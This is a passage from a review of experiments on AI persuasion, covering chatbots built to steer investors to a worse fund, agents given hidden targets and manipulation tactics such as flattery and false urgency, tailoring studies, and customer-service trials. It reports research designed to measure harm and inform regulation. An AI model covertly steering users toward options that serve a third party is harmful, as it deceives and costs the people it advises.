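The researchers expected the bank's chatbot to influence investors less than the neutral one, because its users knew that the bank might gain from their choice, but the two had about the same influence. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, the shares of investors who chose the better one differed by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −7 to +9). Disclosure could have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly without the experiment detecting it, but it clearly removed at most a small part of the roughly 29-point effect. Investors in both groups rated the advice's influence on their choice at 3.39 out of 5.

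The experiment did not test why disclosure failed, but the wording of the disclosure is one plausible reason. Investors learned from the instructions that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it. Without knowing which fund earned the bank more, an investor could not tell which fund's praise to discount, and could reasonably suppose that the bank earned its bonus by finding her the better fund. The chatbot was instructed to say, if asked, that it had no information about the amount or structure of the payment.

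The disclosure also came in the general instructions, before the investor had decided how much to pay in, rather than beside the recommendation. Even an investor who distrusts the chatbot still has to work out which fund is better by comparing a flat fee with a percentage fee, and more than a third of those with no adviser got this wrong.

The bank version also changed two things at once. It disclosed a financial interest and attached the chatbot to a bank, which may have made it seem more competent. If the bank's name raised trust and the disclosure lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Separating them would require an experiment with a bank chatbot that did not disclose a financial interest.

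A vague notice about a bank's interest had little effect. A notice that named the favoured fund might work better, although the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels identified the promoted books and still left most of the chatbot's influence intact. It might be more useful to tell the investor what the other fund would pay her.

### Why the chatbot outdid human advisers

Compared with lay advisers, the bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered that share by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosure does not explain the chatbot's greater influence, because investors with a lay adviser received the same kind of notice.

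Human advisers' scruples might explain part of the second difference. A person can decide to forgo £2.50 and give honest advice, whereas the chatbot had instructions never to deviate. But the chatbot also did better when promoting the right fund, and in that case an adviser who understood the fees had no reason to hold back.

Lay advisers may also be poor at explaining fees. To check this, the researchers added an exploratory group of 200 investors, each paired with someone who reported working as a financial adviser. In this group, 82.2% of investors chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it, and 38.4% chose it when the adviser promoted the other fund. The figures for the two chatbots combined were 88.6% and 34.8%. The difference between advisers and chatbots was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, when they promoted the better fund, and was not significant when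 they promoted the worse one. The chatbots may be slightly more persuasive than professionals, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Even if they are not, a bank would have a reason to prefer a chatbot, since it can talk to every customer at once and costs very little per conversation.

The transcripts rule out some explanations for the gap in influence between chatbots and human advisers. Investors did not talk to the chatbots for longer, and most commonly sent a single message to either kind of adviser. The chatbots mentioned the fees in 90.8% of conversations and the human advisers in 80.5%, and both gave clear recommendations at similar rates. Human advisers more often argued from returns or performance, which could hardly distinguish two funds that followed the same index. They did this in 59 of 800 conversations, compared with one of 1,200 for the chatbots. None of these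 differences in argument accounted for the gap, and neither did differences in style, such as the chatbots' more analytical language or the human advisers' more positive tone.

Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of the advice in each transcript from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was a person or a chatbot. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. Each extra point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor picked the promoted fund. When the researchers controlled for this score, the gap between chatbots and people in how often investors picked that fund shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. When they also controlled for style, the gap was 6.3 percentage points.

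This is only suggestive. The model was rating text that it had largely written itself, though Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar ratings. More importantly, a high persuasiveness score doesn't show what made the advice persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, and some may have trusted it more because it was one. The researchers propose separating the effect of the label from that of the wording by giving people identical advice under different labels.

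### Other agents with hidden goals

Two further studies gave agents goals unknown to the user. Both suggest that the goal matters more than any special technique, although neither measures harm as cleanly as the fund experiment.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recruited 233 people to work through imaginary dilemmas with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half faced shopping decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a clothing website. In each decision, one of the four options fitted the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The others were a product that might not exist, one that was too expensive and one whose low price hid continuing fees. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

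A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden target option, and its prompt awarded it 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. In the shopping tasks, people shifted towards a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one given the list of tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, which does not match its detailed results.) People shifted towards the good option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral agent and about 5% with each of the other two.

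A harmful shift could be a move from one bad option to another, so not every shift means that someone gave up a good choice. Each group had only about 40 people, who made three purchases each and didn't spend their own money. All three agents had the participants' personality scores, so the study can't show whether tailoring made the manipulation more effective.

In the shopping tasks, 86.8% of people with the manipulative agent described it as helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose agent had the list of tactics, even though both agents worked against them. When asked for their general impressions, 13.2% and 28.9% respectively mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The tactics did not detectably increase harmful choices and may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice, although the difference in how many people mentioned it could be due to chance.

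The second, much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The Google DeepMind researchers covered public policy, health and finance. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either talked to a model that secretly favoured one fund or read information cards, before dividing the money again.

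One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same covert goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. Among participants who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched their majority holding to the promoted fund after talking to the first version, 62% after talking to the second, and 35% after the cards. People who talked to either model were also more willing to stake a small bonus on their final allocation (62% and 60%, compared with 52% for the cards).

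A risky fund suits some people and a stable one suits others, so these switches are not necessarily mistakes, and the study measures influence rather than harm. The cards were also one-sided, with three arguments for the promoted fund and three against its rival. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided cards do. An honest adviser might have influenced them just as much. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details.

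In the policy conversations, the researchers also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model, yet the two models changed people's views about equally often. The counts are rough, because a language model did the counting and agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of difficult cases. Still, the result is similar to the one for GPT-4o's list of tactics. A company that bans a list of manipulative phrases but leaves its agent's goal unchanged may do little to reduce the agent's influence.

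For food supplements, however, the model with only a covert goal changed people's preferences no more than the cards did, and the model told to manipulate changed them somewhat more. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive. The results for funds may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent would sell supplements.

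### What regulators could check

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should look at an agent's objectives and recommendations instead of relying on disclosure. The EU's investment services law, MiFID II, already requires firms to act in the client's best interests and to consider whether an equivalent product would serve the client as well. It also bans incentives for staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. They also note a possible gap in the law, because a chatbot that recommends only a provider and not a particular fund, as in their experiment, may not legally be giving investment advice.

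The US Securities and Exchange Commission has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products to a retail customer is not in the customer's best interest. The funds in this experiment differed only in cost, so the principle would apply.

Their most concrete proposal is a test for dominated products. If a product offers the same benefits as another but never pays more and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend it without recording a reason specific to the client. Firms would also record each recommendation and the alternatives they considered. In the University of Bayreuth press release, Herweg also calls for monitoring and audits to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests.

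Such a test would be easy to defend, because only the seller benefits from a dominated product. But a firm would have to check each recommendation against the customer's details rather than check its product list once, because Fund A is the right choice for someone who pays in 45 units but the wrong one for someone who pays in 100. The test would also miss most steering. It would not have flagged either fund in the Google DeepMind study or any book in the bookshop, since none of them was worse for everyone in every case.

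The researchers suggest customer ratings as a second warning sign. Investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A bank with thousands of ratings could detect a difference like that if it had an honest version of the chatbot for comparison. Without one, the bank would probably take a rating of 3.75 to mean that customers were satisfied.

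## Does tailoring itself make an agent more persuasive?

The bank's chatbot steered many people into the worse fund even though it had no information about them beyond the amount they were paying in. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that an agent becomes much more powerful once it has data about the user. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), a paper on using data about individuals or small groups to fit messages to them, describes a possible "manipulation machine" that would target each person's particular vulnerabilities without human help. Testing this assumption requires having the same agent argue for the same thing with and without the data.

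### The flood-barrier experiment

In the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget to cover the risks of a new flood-barrier system in Harborview, a fictional city. The budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants chose a budget and rated their confidence in the experts behind it before and after chatting with an assistant that argued against those experts.

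The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used the same arguments with everyone to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to look at the budget again.

The researchers varied two features of the assistant. The warm version praised the participant's questions and used emojis, and the neutral version did neither. The contextualised version drew analogies from the participant's background, so a nurse might have read that the barrier's sensors work like a heart monitor. Combining these gave four versions, and about 100 people talked to each.

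| Assistant | Average drop in confidence in the experts (0–100 scale) | Rejected the budget after first approving it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The plain assistant, which used neither contextualisation nor warmth, was the most persuasive. After adjustment for differences between participants, adding contextualisation alone reduced its effect by 7.6 points (95% interval from 1.0 to 14.2) and adding warmth alone by 7.7 points (1.1 to 14.3). With both cues, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

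The evidence that either cue backfires on its own is fairly weak. Both effects were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and significant results in such cases tend to be overestimates. Averaged over the warm and neutral assistants, contextualisation lowered persuasion by 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 2.9. The safest conclusion is that contextualisation brought no large general gain.

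The comparison between the two warm assistants is probably the most relevant to companies, because customer agents are usually friendly. The estimate favours contextualisation by 4.1 points, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 10.7, so the experiment doesn't establish whether references to a customer's background help an agent that is already warm.

Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after the chat, while only 11 of the other 116 switched to approving it. The share who switched to rejection did not differ detectably among the four assistants, but each assistant chatted with only about 70 people who had first approved, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant. Some people may have changed their minds simply because the survey gave them a second chance, but that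 alone would hardly explain why the changes went so heavily towards rejection.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the plain assistant's success, none of which they tested. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about a flood budget, whereas praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to win people over. Contextualised answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words, which weren't about the budget, may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't explain why the two cues worked better together, because contextualisation added as many words to the warm answers as to the neutral ones. Perhaps personal references seem more natural from a friendly assistant than from a neutral one.

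### Announced and unannounced tailoring

The contextualised assistant introduced its explanations with the words "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's job, field or hobby. The researchers also told participants in this group beforehand that the assistant would use such details. They made the tailoring explicit because unnoticed personalisation had caused problems in earlier experiments. Participants' agreement that the assistant had used their background averaged 5.6 out of 7 with the contextualised assistants and 3.9 with the others.

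This is a fair test of announced tailoring, but it tells us little about subtle tailoring. Yazan and colleagues use a classification from health communication that separates framing a message in someone's own context from openly claiming to have customised it. Their assistant did both at once. The announcement may have made people wary while the analogies helped persuade them, and testing this would require a version with the analogies but no announcement. Shops sometimes announce their tailoring, with phrases like "based on your recent purchases", but they don't need customers to notice it.

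Two other experiments did not tell participants about the tailoring. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and the UK discussed an everyday question about money, work, health, privacy or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first answered a questionnaire about their background, personality, moral values and life goals. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a statement related to their question.

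In four of the six versions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial. A harmful incentive might be to steer the user towards spending money and choosing sponsored options, and its prosocial counterpart was to point out cheaper alternatives. In half of the versions, the model also received the user's questionnaire answers, with instructions to use them but never mention having them.

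When the incentive was harmful, beliefs moved 9.7 points in the intended direction without the personal data and 10.4 points with it. The averages and spreads that Shen and colleagues report imply an interval of about −4 to +5 points for the difference, which rules out a large average gain but not a small one. When the incentive was prosocial, beliefs barely moved in the intended direction with or without the data. Shen and colleagues emphasise that harmful incentives shifted beliefs more, but they also note that prosocial ones may have pushed people towards views they already held, leaving little room for change.

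In the two versions with no incentive, the model gave balanced advice and beliefs shifted by only 1.4 points on average. Giving the model a harmful goal made a much bigger difference than giving it a detailed profile of the user.

*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür et al., 2026) found a result more favourable to tailoring, but in a much smaller sample. Its 113 participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, divided imaginary resources between three options, such as six hours between cardio, strength and flexibility training. Other tasks involved diets and investments. A chat agent that looked like a robot then argued for whichever option the person had given the least.

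The study varied the information in the agent's prompt. Some agents had an outgoing, assertive personality. Some received details of the setting, such as what each training plan contained. Others received details about the user, including age, tendency to conform and transcripts of earlier chats with the agent, with instructions to use these only implicitly so as not to seem intrusive.

With a basic prompt, the agent moved people 6.4% of the maximum possible distance towards its option. The figure was 11.0% with information about the user, 10.3% with a personality and 9.3% with details of the setting. The overall effect of user information was significant and stayed significant when the researchers changed how they measured attitudes to the agent's messages, whereas the effect of setting details did not. But each of these four groups had only 20 to 26 people, and four further groups that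 combined kinds of information had eight or fewer each. The researchers advise caution because of the limited statistical power. The user information also combined a profile with a memory of earlier conversations, and that memory may make an agent more convincing simply because it makes the agent easier to talk to.

### Tailored arguments about politics

Most of the other evidence concerns political opinions, and the earlier experiments used written messages instead of conversations. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written appeals as more persuasive when the appeals matched their political ideology. Participants also said how much of $100 they would donate to the politician behind each message. When two participants differed by a fairly typical amount in how liberal they were, the more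 liberal one offered, on average, about $2 more to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. The researchers also tested iPhone ads written for outgoing or reserved people. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political ads to suit readers' personalities, and the rewritten ads did slightly better than generic ones.

Other studies found no clear gain from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected ten facts about each participant, including age, occupation and party. Some participants read a message written for their own profile, some read one written for a false profile, and some read the best untailored message. Tailoring did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025)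 also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

A debate experiment, reported in the working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), is often cited as evidence that personalisation makes AI unusually persuasive. Two of its researchers, Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, later worked on the bookshop chatbot. Each participant debated a question, such as whether the US should keep the penny, for about ten minutes. The participant was randomly assigned a side and an opponent, which was either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

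The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), reports that GPT-4 with participants' personal details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human who lacked them. Excluding ties, this means the tailored model was more persuasive than a person 64.4% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the details than without them.

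The 81.2% figure compares a tailored machine with an untailored human, so it mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of being GPT-4. Isolating tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details. The researchers first reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tailoring had no effect, and the usual threshold is 0.05.) In September 2026, an *Author Correction* changed it to 0.07. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Converted in the same way as before, this would mean that tailored GPT-4 beats untailored GPT-4 about 60% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. With 150 debates in each version, the experiment was too small to show whether tailoring has no effect or a large one.

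*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of personalising. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. In the third method, a separate model used the same information to choose the reply it predicted would persuade that participant most.

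On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. The interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain was probably real, but it was about a twentieth of the 8.3-point effect of models told only to be as persuasive as possible. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, shows how an experiment can make tailoring look more powerful than it is. According to Yazan and colleagues, chatbots in the first three experiments tailored their answers to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when a fourth experiment included a control group without personalised answers, the two groups did not differ significantly. The bookshop study has a similar problem because its models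 also chose when to personalise. Yazan and colleagues also criticise a well-known experiment on conspiracy beliefs because every persuasive conversation was personalised, so the experiment can't show whether personalisation was responsible for its success.

### Why the results conflict

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the ideology and iPhone experiments, argued in 2024 that it is more useful to ask when personalisation works than whether it does. In their framework, tailoring to a trait should help only if that trait matters to the person. A woman of 45 who seldom thinks about her age has little reason to respond to a message written for 45-year-olds. Teeny and Matz therefore expect tailoring to personality or moral values to work better than tailoring to demographics.

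Teeny and Matz were responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, who disagreed with them less than the exchange might suggest. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that their null result doesn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion. They had tested one model with one prompting method, and said in the original paper that their findings might be a lower bound.

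The framework fits the early experiments fairly well, since matching messages to ideology or personality helped and matching them to a list of mostly demographic facts did not. It fits the later ones less well. Shen and colleagues gave their model personality scores, moral values and life goals and detected no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues used people's own reasons for their opinions, which people presumably care about more than their age, and the gain was still tiny. The debate experiment used only demographic facts and party, yet its estimate was among the most favourable to tailoring. The framework is testable only if it specifies in advance which traits matter for which decision. Otherwise, its defenders could explain away any null result, for example by saying that these models had the right information and used it badly.

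Another possibility is that tailoring persuades only people whose opinions are weak or moderate, not those with strong personal feelings. Yazan and colleagues cite the debate experiment as evidence for this. It was one reason for inventing Harborview, since nobody could already have an opinion about its flood barriers. If weak opinions were enough for tailoring to work, contextualisation should have done well there, but it didn't.

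How an agent uses the data probably matters more. An analogy from someone's hobby doesn't change the argument. Yazan and colleagues contrast this with another experiment, in which explanations that reflected people's own criteria for a decision made them agree more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. Superficial matching can even backfire, as when people relied less on language models that imitated their own social group's way of speaking.

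The best-supported explanation is that an untailored language model is already hard to improve on, partly because it adapts without stored data. In a sample of conversations, Vonschallen and colleagues found personalised arguments in 48.1% of messages from agents with user information and 17.8% of messages from agents without it. One participant told the agent to consider their age, and the agent adjusted its suggestion at once. The "untailored" agents in these experiments lack stored information about the person, but a few turns of conversation can make up for some of that.

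Generic arguments also work well if they contain enough facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing models to provide information added 2.3 points to the effect of the basic instruction, about five times the gain from personalisation. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so personalisation added about as much as one or two more claims. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

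Tailoring looks more persuasive when it is compared with a weaker alternative. In the ideology experiment, the alternative to a matching message was one written for the other side, which may well be less persuasive than an untailored message. In the debate experiment, the main comparison was with a human. When the alternative was the same model making a good untailored argument, the estimated gain was mostly small or undetectable. The exceptions are the robot agent study and perhaps the debate experiment, but both had too few participants to be conclusive.

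### From opinions to purchases

A voter's age or job rarely gives her a reason to favour a policy, so tailoring a political message mostly changes its framing. The experiments on politics are therefore a good guide to selling that tailors only the framing, but a poor guide when a customer's data gives her a reason to prefer a product, as it often does. Ruth, the phone customer, uses 12 gigabytes a month, so a 15-gigabyte plan suits her better than a 5-gigabyte one. Her night shifts don't affect how much data she needs, so mentioning them would change only the framing.

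An agent that mentions the night shifts is doing what the flood-barrier assistant did, and the evidence suggests the company would gain little from it. None of the political experiments tested using personal details to choose the offer itself, as an agent does when it uses the 12 gigabytes to choose the plan. This could easily have a larger effect on sales, because an offer that suits the customer is more attractive however the agent words it.

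The experiments closest to commerce also have gaps. Shen and colleagues included purchases among their topics, but they pooled the results for commercial influence with those for four other types of incentive. They measured beliefs, not what people bought. The robot agent promoted imaginary investments and training plans.

Sales conversations may also leave an agent less time to learn about the customer. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in that research, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled discussions outside an experiment. In the fund experiment, investors most often sent the chatbot a single message. A stored customer record might help more in such a short exchange,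 because the agent has little other information about the customer. This is a guess, because none of the experiments described here varied conversation length and the amount of personal data together.

### Small effects and vulnerable customers

A small average effect can still matter to a company with millions of customers. Suppose personalisation raised the acceptance rate for upgrades from 30% to 30.4%. Over ten million conversations, that would mean 40,000 more upgrades at almost no extra cost, because the agent loads the customer's record anyway.

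This calculation assumes that the effect extends to purchases. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 0.43 points on an opinion scale, which does not convert directly into a percentage of customers. In the flood-barrier experiment, assistants produced similar decisions even though their effects on confidence differed by about seven points. An experiment would need roughly 200,000 customers in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 30.4%. Few academics could recruit so many, but a large phone company could run the test in its ordinary dealings with customers.

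The argument from scale also applies to everything else that makes an agent more persuasive. If a 0.43-point gain from tailoring is a concern across millions of customers, the 2.3-point gain from simply instructing the agent to use more facts is a greater one, and it requires no personal data. Rules that only restrict the use of customer records would leave most of an agent's persuasive power unaffected.

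Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean everyone moved by 0.43, or that one person in 25 moved by about 11 points and the rest not at all. Personalisation could even make an agent more persuasive to some people and less to others, with the effects cancelling out. Shen and colleagues think that such differences probably exist and that their group averages masked them.

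They also have some evidence that vulnerable people are hard to identify from a general profile. They asked four language models to predict from the transcripts how far each participant's belief would move. Adding the participant's background and personality scores barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions, which had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.46 without this information and 0.45 with it. Only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. But these were general-purpose models working from a questionnaire. A company with years of purchase and complaint records could train a system specifically to find customers who give in easily, and it might do much better.

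To show that tailoring endangers vulnerable customers, researchers would have to define that group in advance, for example as people in debt or people who struggle with percentages. They would then have to compare tailored and untailored agents inside and outside the group, using decisions that can leave someone measurably worse off, as the fund experiment did. Finding a difference between groups usually takes many more participants than finding an average effect. Following people over time would also help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, but this was the effect of the whole conversation, not of personalisation.

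Ethics limits such experiments, because researchers can't knowingly push people in debt towards a bad loan. Shen and colleagues left out extreme and high-stakes situations for this reason, and warn that their results may understate the effect manipulation can have on medical or financial decisions. A company that already tests different prompts on its customers could instead use its own records to check whether the personalised version led customers with payment problems to buy more expensive plans, and whether they later cancelled or fell behind on their bills.

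## How tailored service affects satisfaction, trust and the sense of control

Customer data can help an agent solve a customer's problem, a use that has little to do with persuasion. Suppose Ruth's phone keeps losing its signal at home, and she contacts the company for the third time in a week. An agent that can read her record knows which handset she has, that she has already restarted it twice on a colleague's advice, and that a mast near her street failed on Monday. It can skip the steps that didn't work, spare Ruth from explaining everything again, and use her bill to calculate any money the company owes her.

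How much customers gain from this in practice is unclear, because most large field experiments with real customers compare service with and without AI. Few compare AI that uses information about the customer with AI that doesn't.

### Field experiments with real customers

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied the human agents who handle refunds, returns and late deliveries on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an AI assistant and left 3,045 without one. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

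Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of rated chats that scored one or two by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. These averages cover all chats, but agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of them. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions raised ratings by about 0.18 points. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%.

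The likely reason is that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same. The assistant could help an agent explain a refusal more quickly and clearly, but it couldn't turn the refusal into a refund. Customers can therefore like a service more without getting a better result from it, much as readers in the bookshop rated the chat above the search page. The time savings were also tiny, at about three seconds in identifying the problem and five seconds over a chat of nearly eight minutes, so customers may have been responding mostly to how the agents wrote. (Repeat contact is an imperfect measure of failure too, because a customer who gives up doesn't come back either.)

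When agents used the assistant, customers sent shorter messages and fewer pictures, and more often replied with a brief confirmation. Perhaps they had less to explain, as they should when service is good. They may also have accepted the agent's diagnosis instead of fully describing the problem.

The effects differed greatly between agents. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings. It lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant led top agents to spend more time in other customers' chats and reply more slowly. The size of the gain for the bottom fifth is a little suspicious. Their ratings with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect, which would mean that similar agents without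 it hardly improved. But people with unusually low scores in one month tend to do better the next month anyway.

Other companies may not see even the small average gain in ratings. Ni and colleagues contrast their results with Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues' earlier study of technical support for businesses, in which an AI assistant helped agents resolve more problems per hour but barely changed customer satisfaction.

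On Taobao, a person still wrote or approved every message, but in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that answered customers directly at a large international online retailer. The experiment included 44,614 people who asked for help before buying in September and October 2023. Two-thirds got the chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying no service was available. The chatbot raised spending per customer by 16.3% and the share of customers who made a purchase from about 6.0% to 7.3%.

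Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents, a harder test than comparing it with leaving questions unanswered. The chatbot alone performed about as well as the human agents. Customers whose chatbot could pass them to a person spent 11.5% more than customers served only by people, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. This result gives some support to keeping human agents available, even for a company that cares only about sales.

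Customers who got the chatbot did not return goods more often, and the share of good reviews rose slightly. This is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't talking people into purchases they regretted, but the average buyer spent only about $27, and many people won't bother to return something that cheap. The retailer did not release the conversations, so outsiders can't check how much of the increase came from useful answers and how much from persuasion. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others were its paid consultants.

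The retailer's test of marketing messages came closest to varying personalisation. Its staff had written about 2,000 phone notifications for hundreds of millions of customers. In an experiment with 13.7 million people, an AI wrote nearly 2.7 million variants, though only about 40% of the treatment group received them. The share of people in the treatment group who bought something was 3% higher, or about five extra buyers per 100,000 people. Returns fell by 11.4%, but total sales did not detectably change.

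The fall in returns is consistent with better-matched messages leading people to products that suited them. But the AI also changed how the messages were written, and they were notifications rather than conversations. None of these experiments varied only how much an agent knew about a customer.

### An agent that reveals private details

The most detailed experiment on personalisation and control used an agent that spoke for the user instead of for a company. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked 450 Americans for real details about their lives, including things they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives, such as a therapy appointment or credit card debt. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then took each participant's place in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or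 a discussion of a family trip.

The researchers varied what the agent knew:

- With full personalisation, it had all the details, including the private ones, and no instruction to keep them secret.
- With privacy-aware personalisation, it had only the details that the participant was willing to share.
- With no personalisation, it had none of them.

They also varied how independently it acted:

- With no autonomy, it drafted each message and waited for the participant to approve or edit it.
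- With full autonomy, it sent everything itself while the participant watched.
- With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent ordinary messages itself but asked for approval whenever a second model judged that a message contained something sensitive.

This gave nine combinations with 50 people in each. Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, trust in the agent and willingness to use it again, all on seven-point scales. The table shows how full personalisation changed these ratings, depending on when the agent asked for approval. The right-hand column combines the study's regression estimates.

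| Effect of full personalisation | Agent asked about every message | Agent asked only about sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern, compared with no personalisation | +2.07 | +0.24 |
| Privacy concern, compared with privacy-aware | +1.39 | +0.66 |
| Trust, compared with no personalisation | −0.97 | −0.38 |
| Trust, compared with privacy-aware | −0.88 | −0.16 |
| Willingness to use, compared with no personalisation | −0.97 | −0.28 |
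| Willingness to use, compared with privacy-aware | −1.10 | −0.05 |

Personalisation that ignored people's wishes was clearly harmful when the agent asked about every message. All six effects were smaller when it asked only about sensitive messages, but only three of the reductions were statistically significant: those for the effect on concern compared with no personalisation, and for the effects on trust and willingness compared with privacy-aware personalisation. Results under full autonomy did not differ detectably from those under no autonomy.

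Among people whose agent had all their details, an agent that asked only about sensitive messages lowered concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49, compared with one that asked every time. This improvement accounts for less than half of the most striking change in the table, the drop from 2.07 to 0.24. The rest came from people whose agent had no personal details. Their concern was about one point higher with the agent that asked only about sensitive messages than with the one that always asked. That agent had nothing private to detect, so it presumably almost never asked, and these people mostly watched it speak for them.

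The left-hand column reflects tailoring by agents that revealed secrets, so it does not show the negative effects of tailoring in general. Everyone in the full-personalisation groups had at least one secret revealed by the agent, and the average was 2.4 secrets in five messages. When participants approved every message, privacy-aware personalisation produced almost the same trust and willingness as no personalisation. Concern was about 0.7 points higher, close to the limit of what chance could explain. The benefit was also small, since 89% of people with privacy-aware agents found them useful, compared with 86% of those whose agents knew nothing about them.

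### Feeling in control and being in control

Zhang and colleagues think that a sense of control explains much of the pattern. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they could control what the agent did with their information. With full personalisation, they rated their control 0.48 points higher when the agent asked only about sensitive messages than when it asked every time. Each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.48 points less privacy concern, so perceived control accounts for about 0.23 points of the 0.79-point reduction in concern. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned the agents but not the feeling of control, and people who were less worried for some other reason may also have felt more in control.

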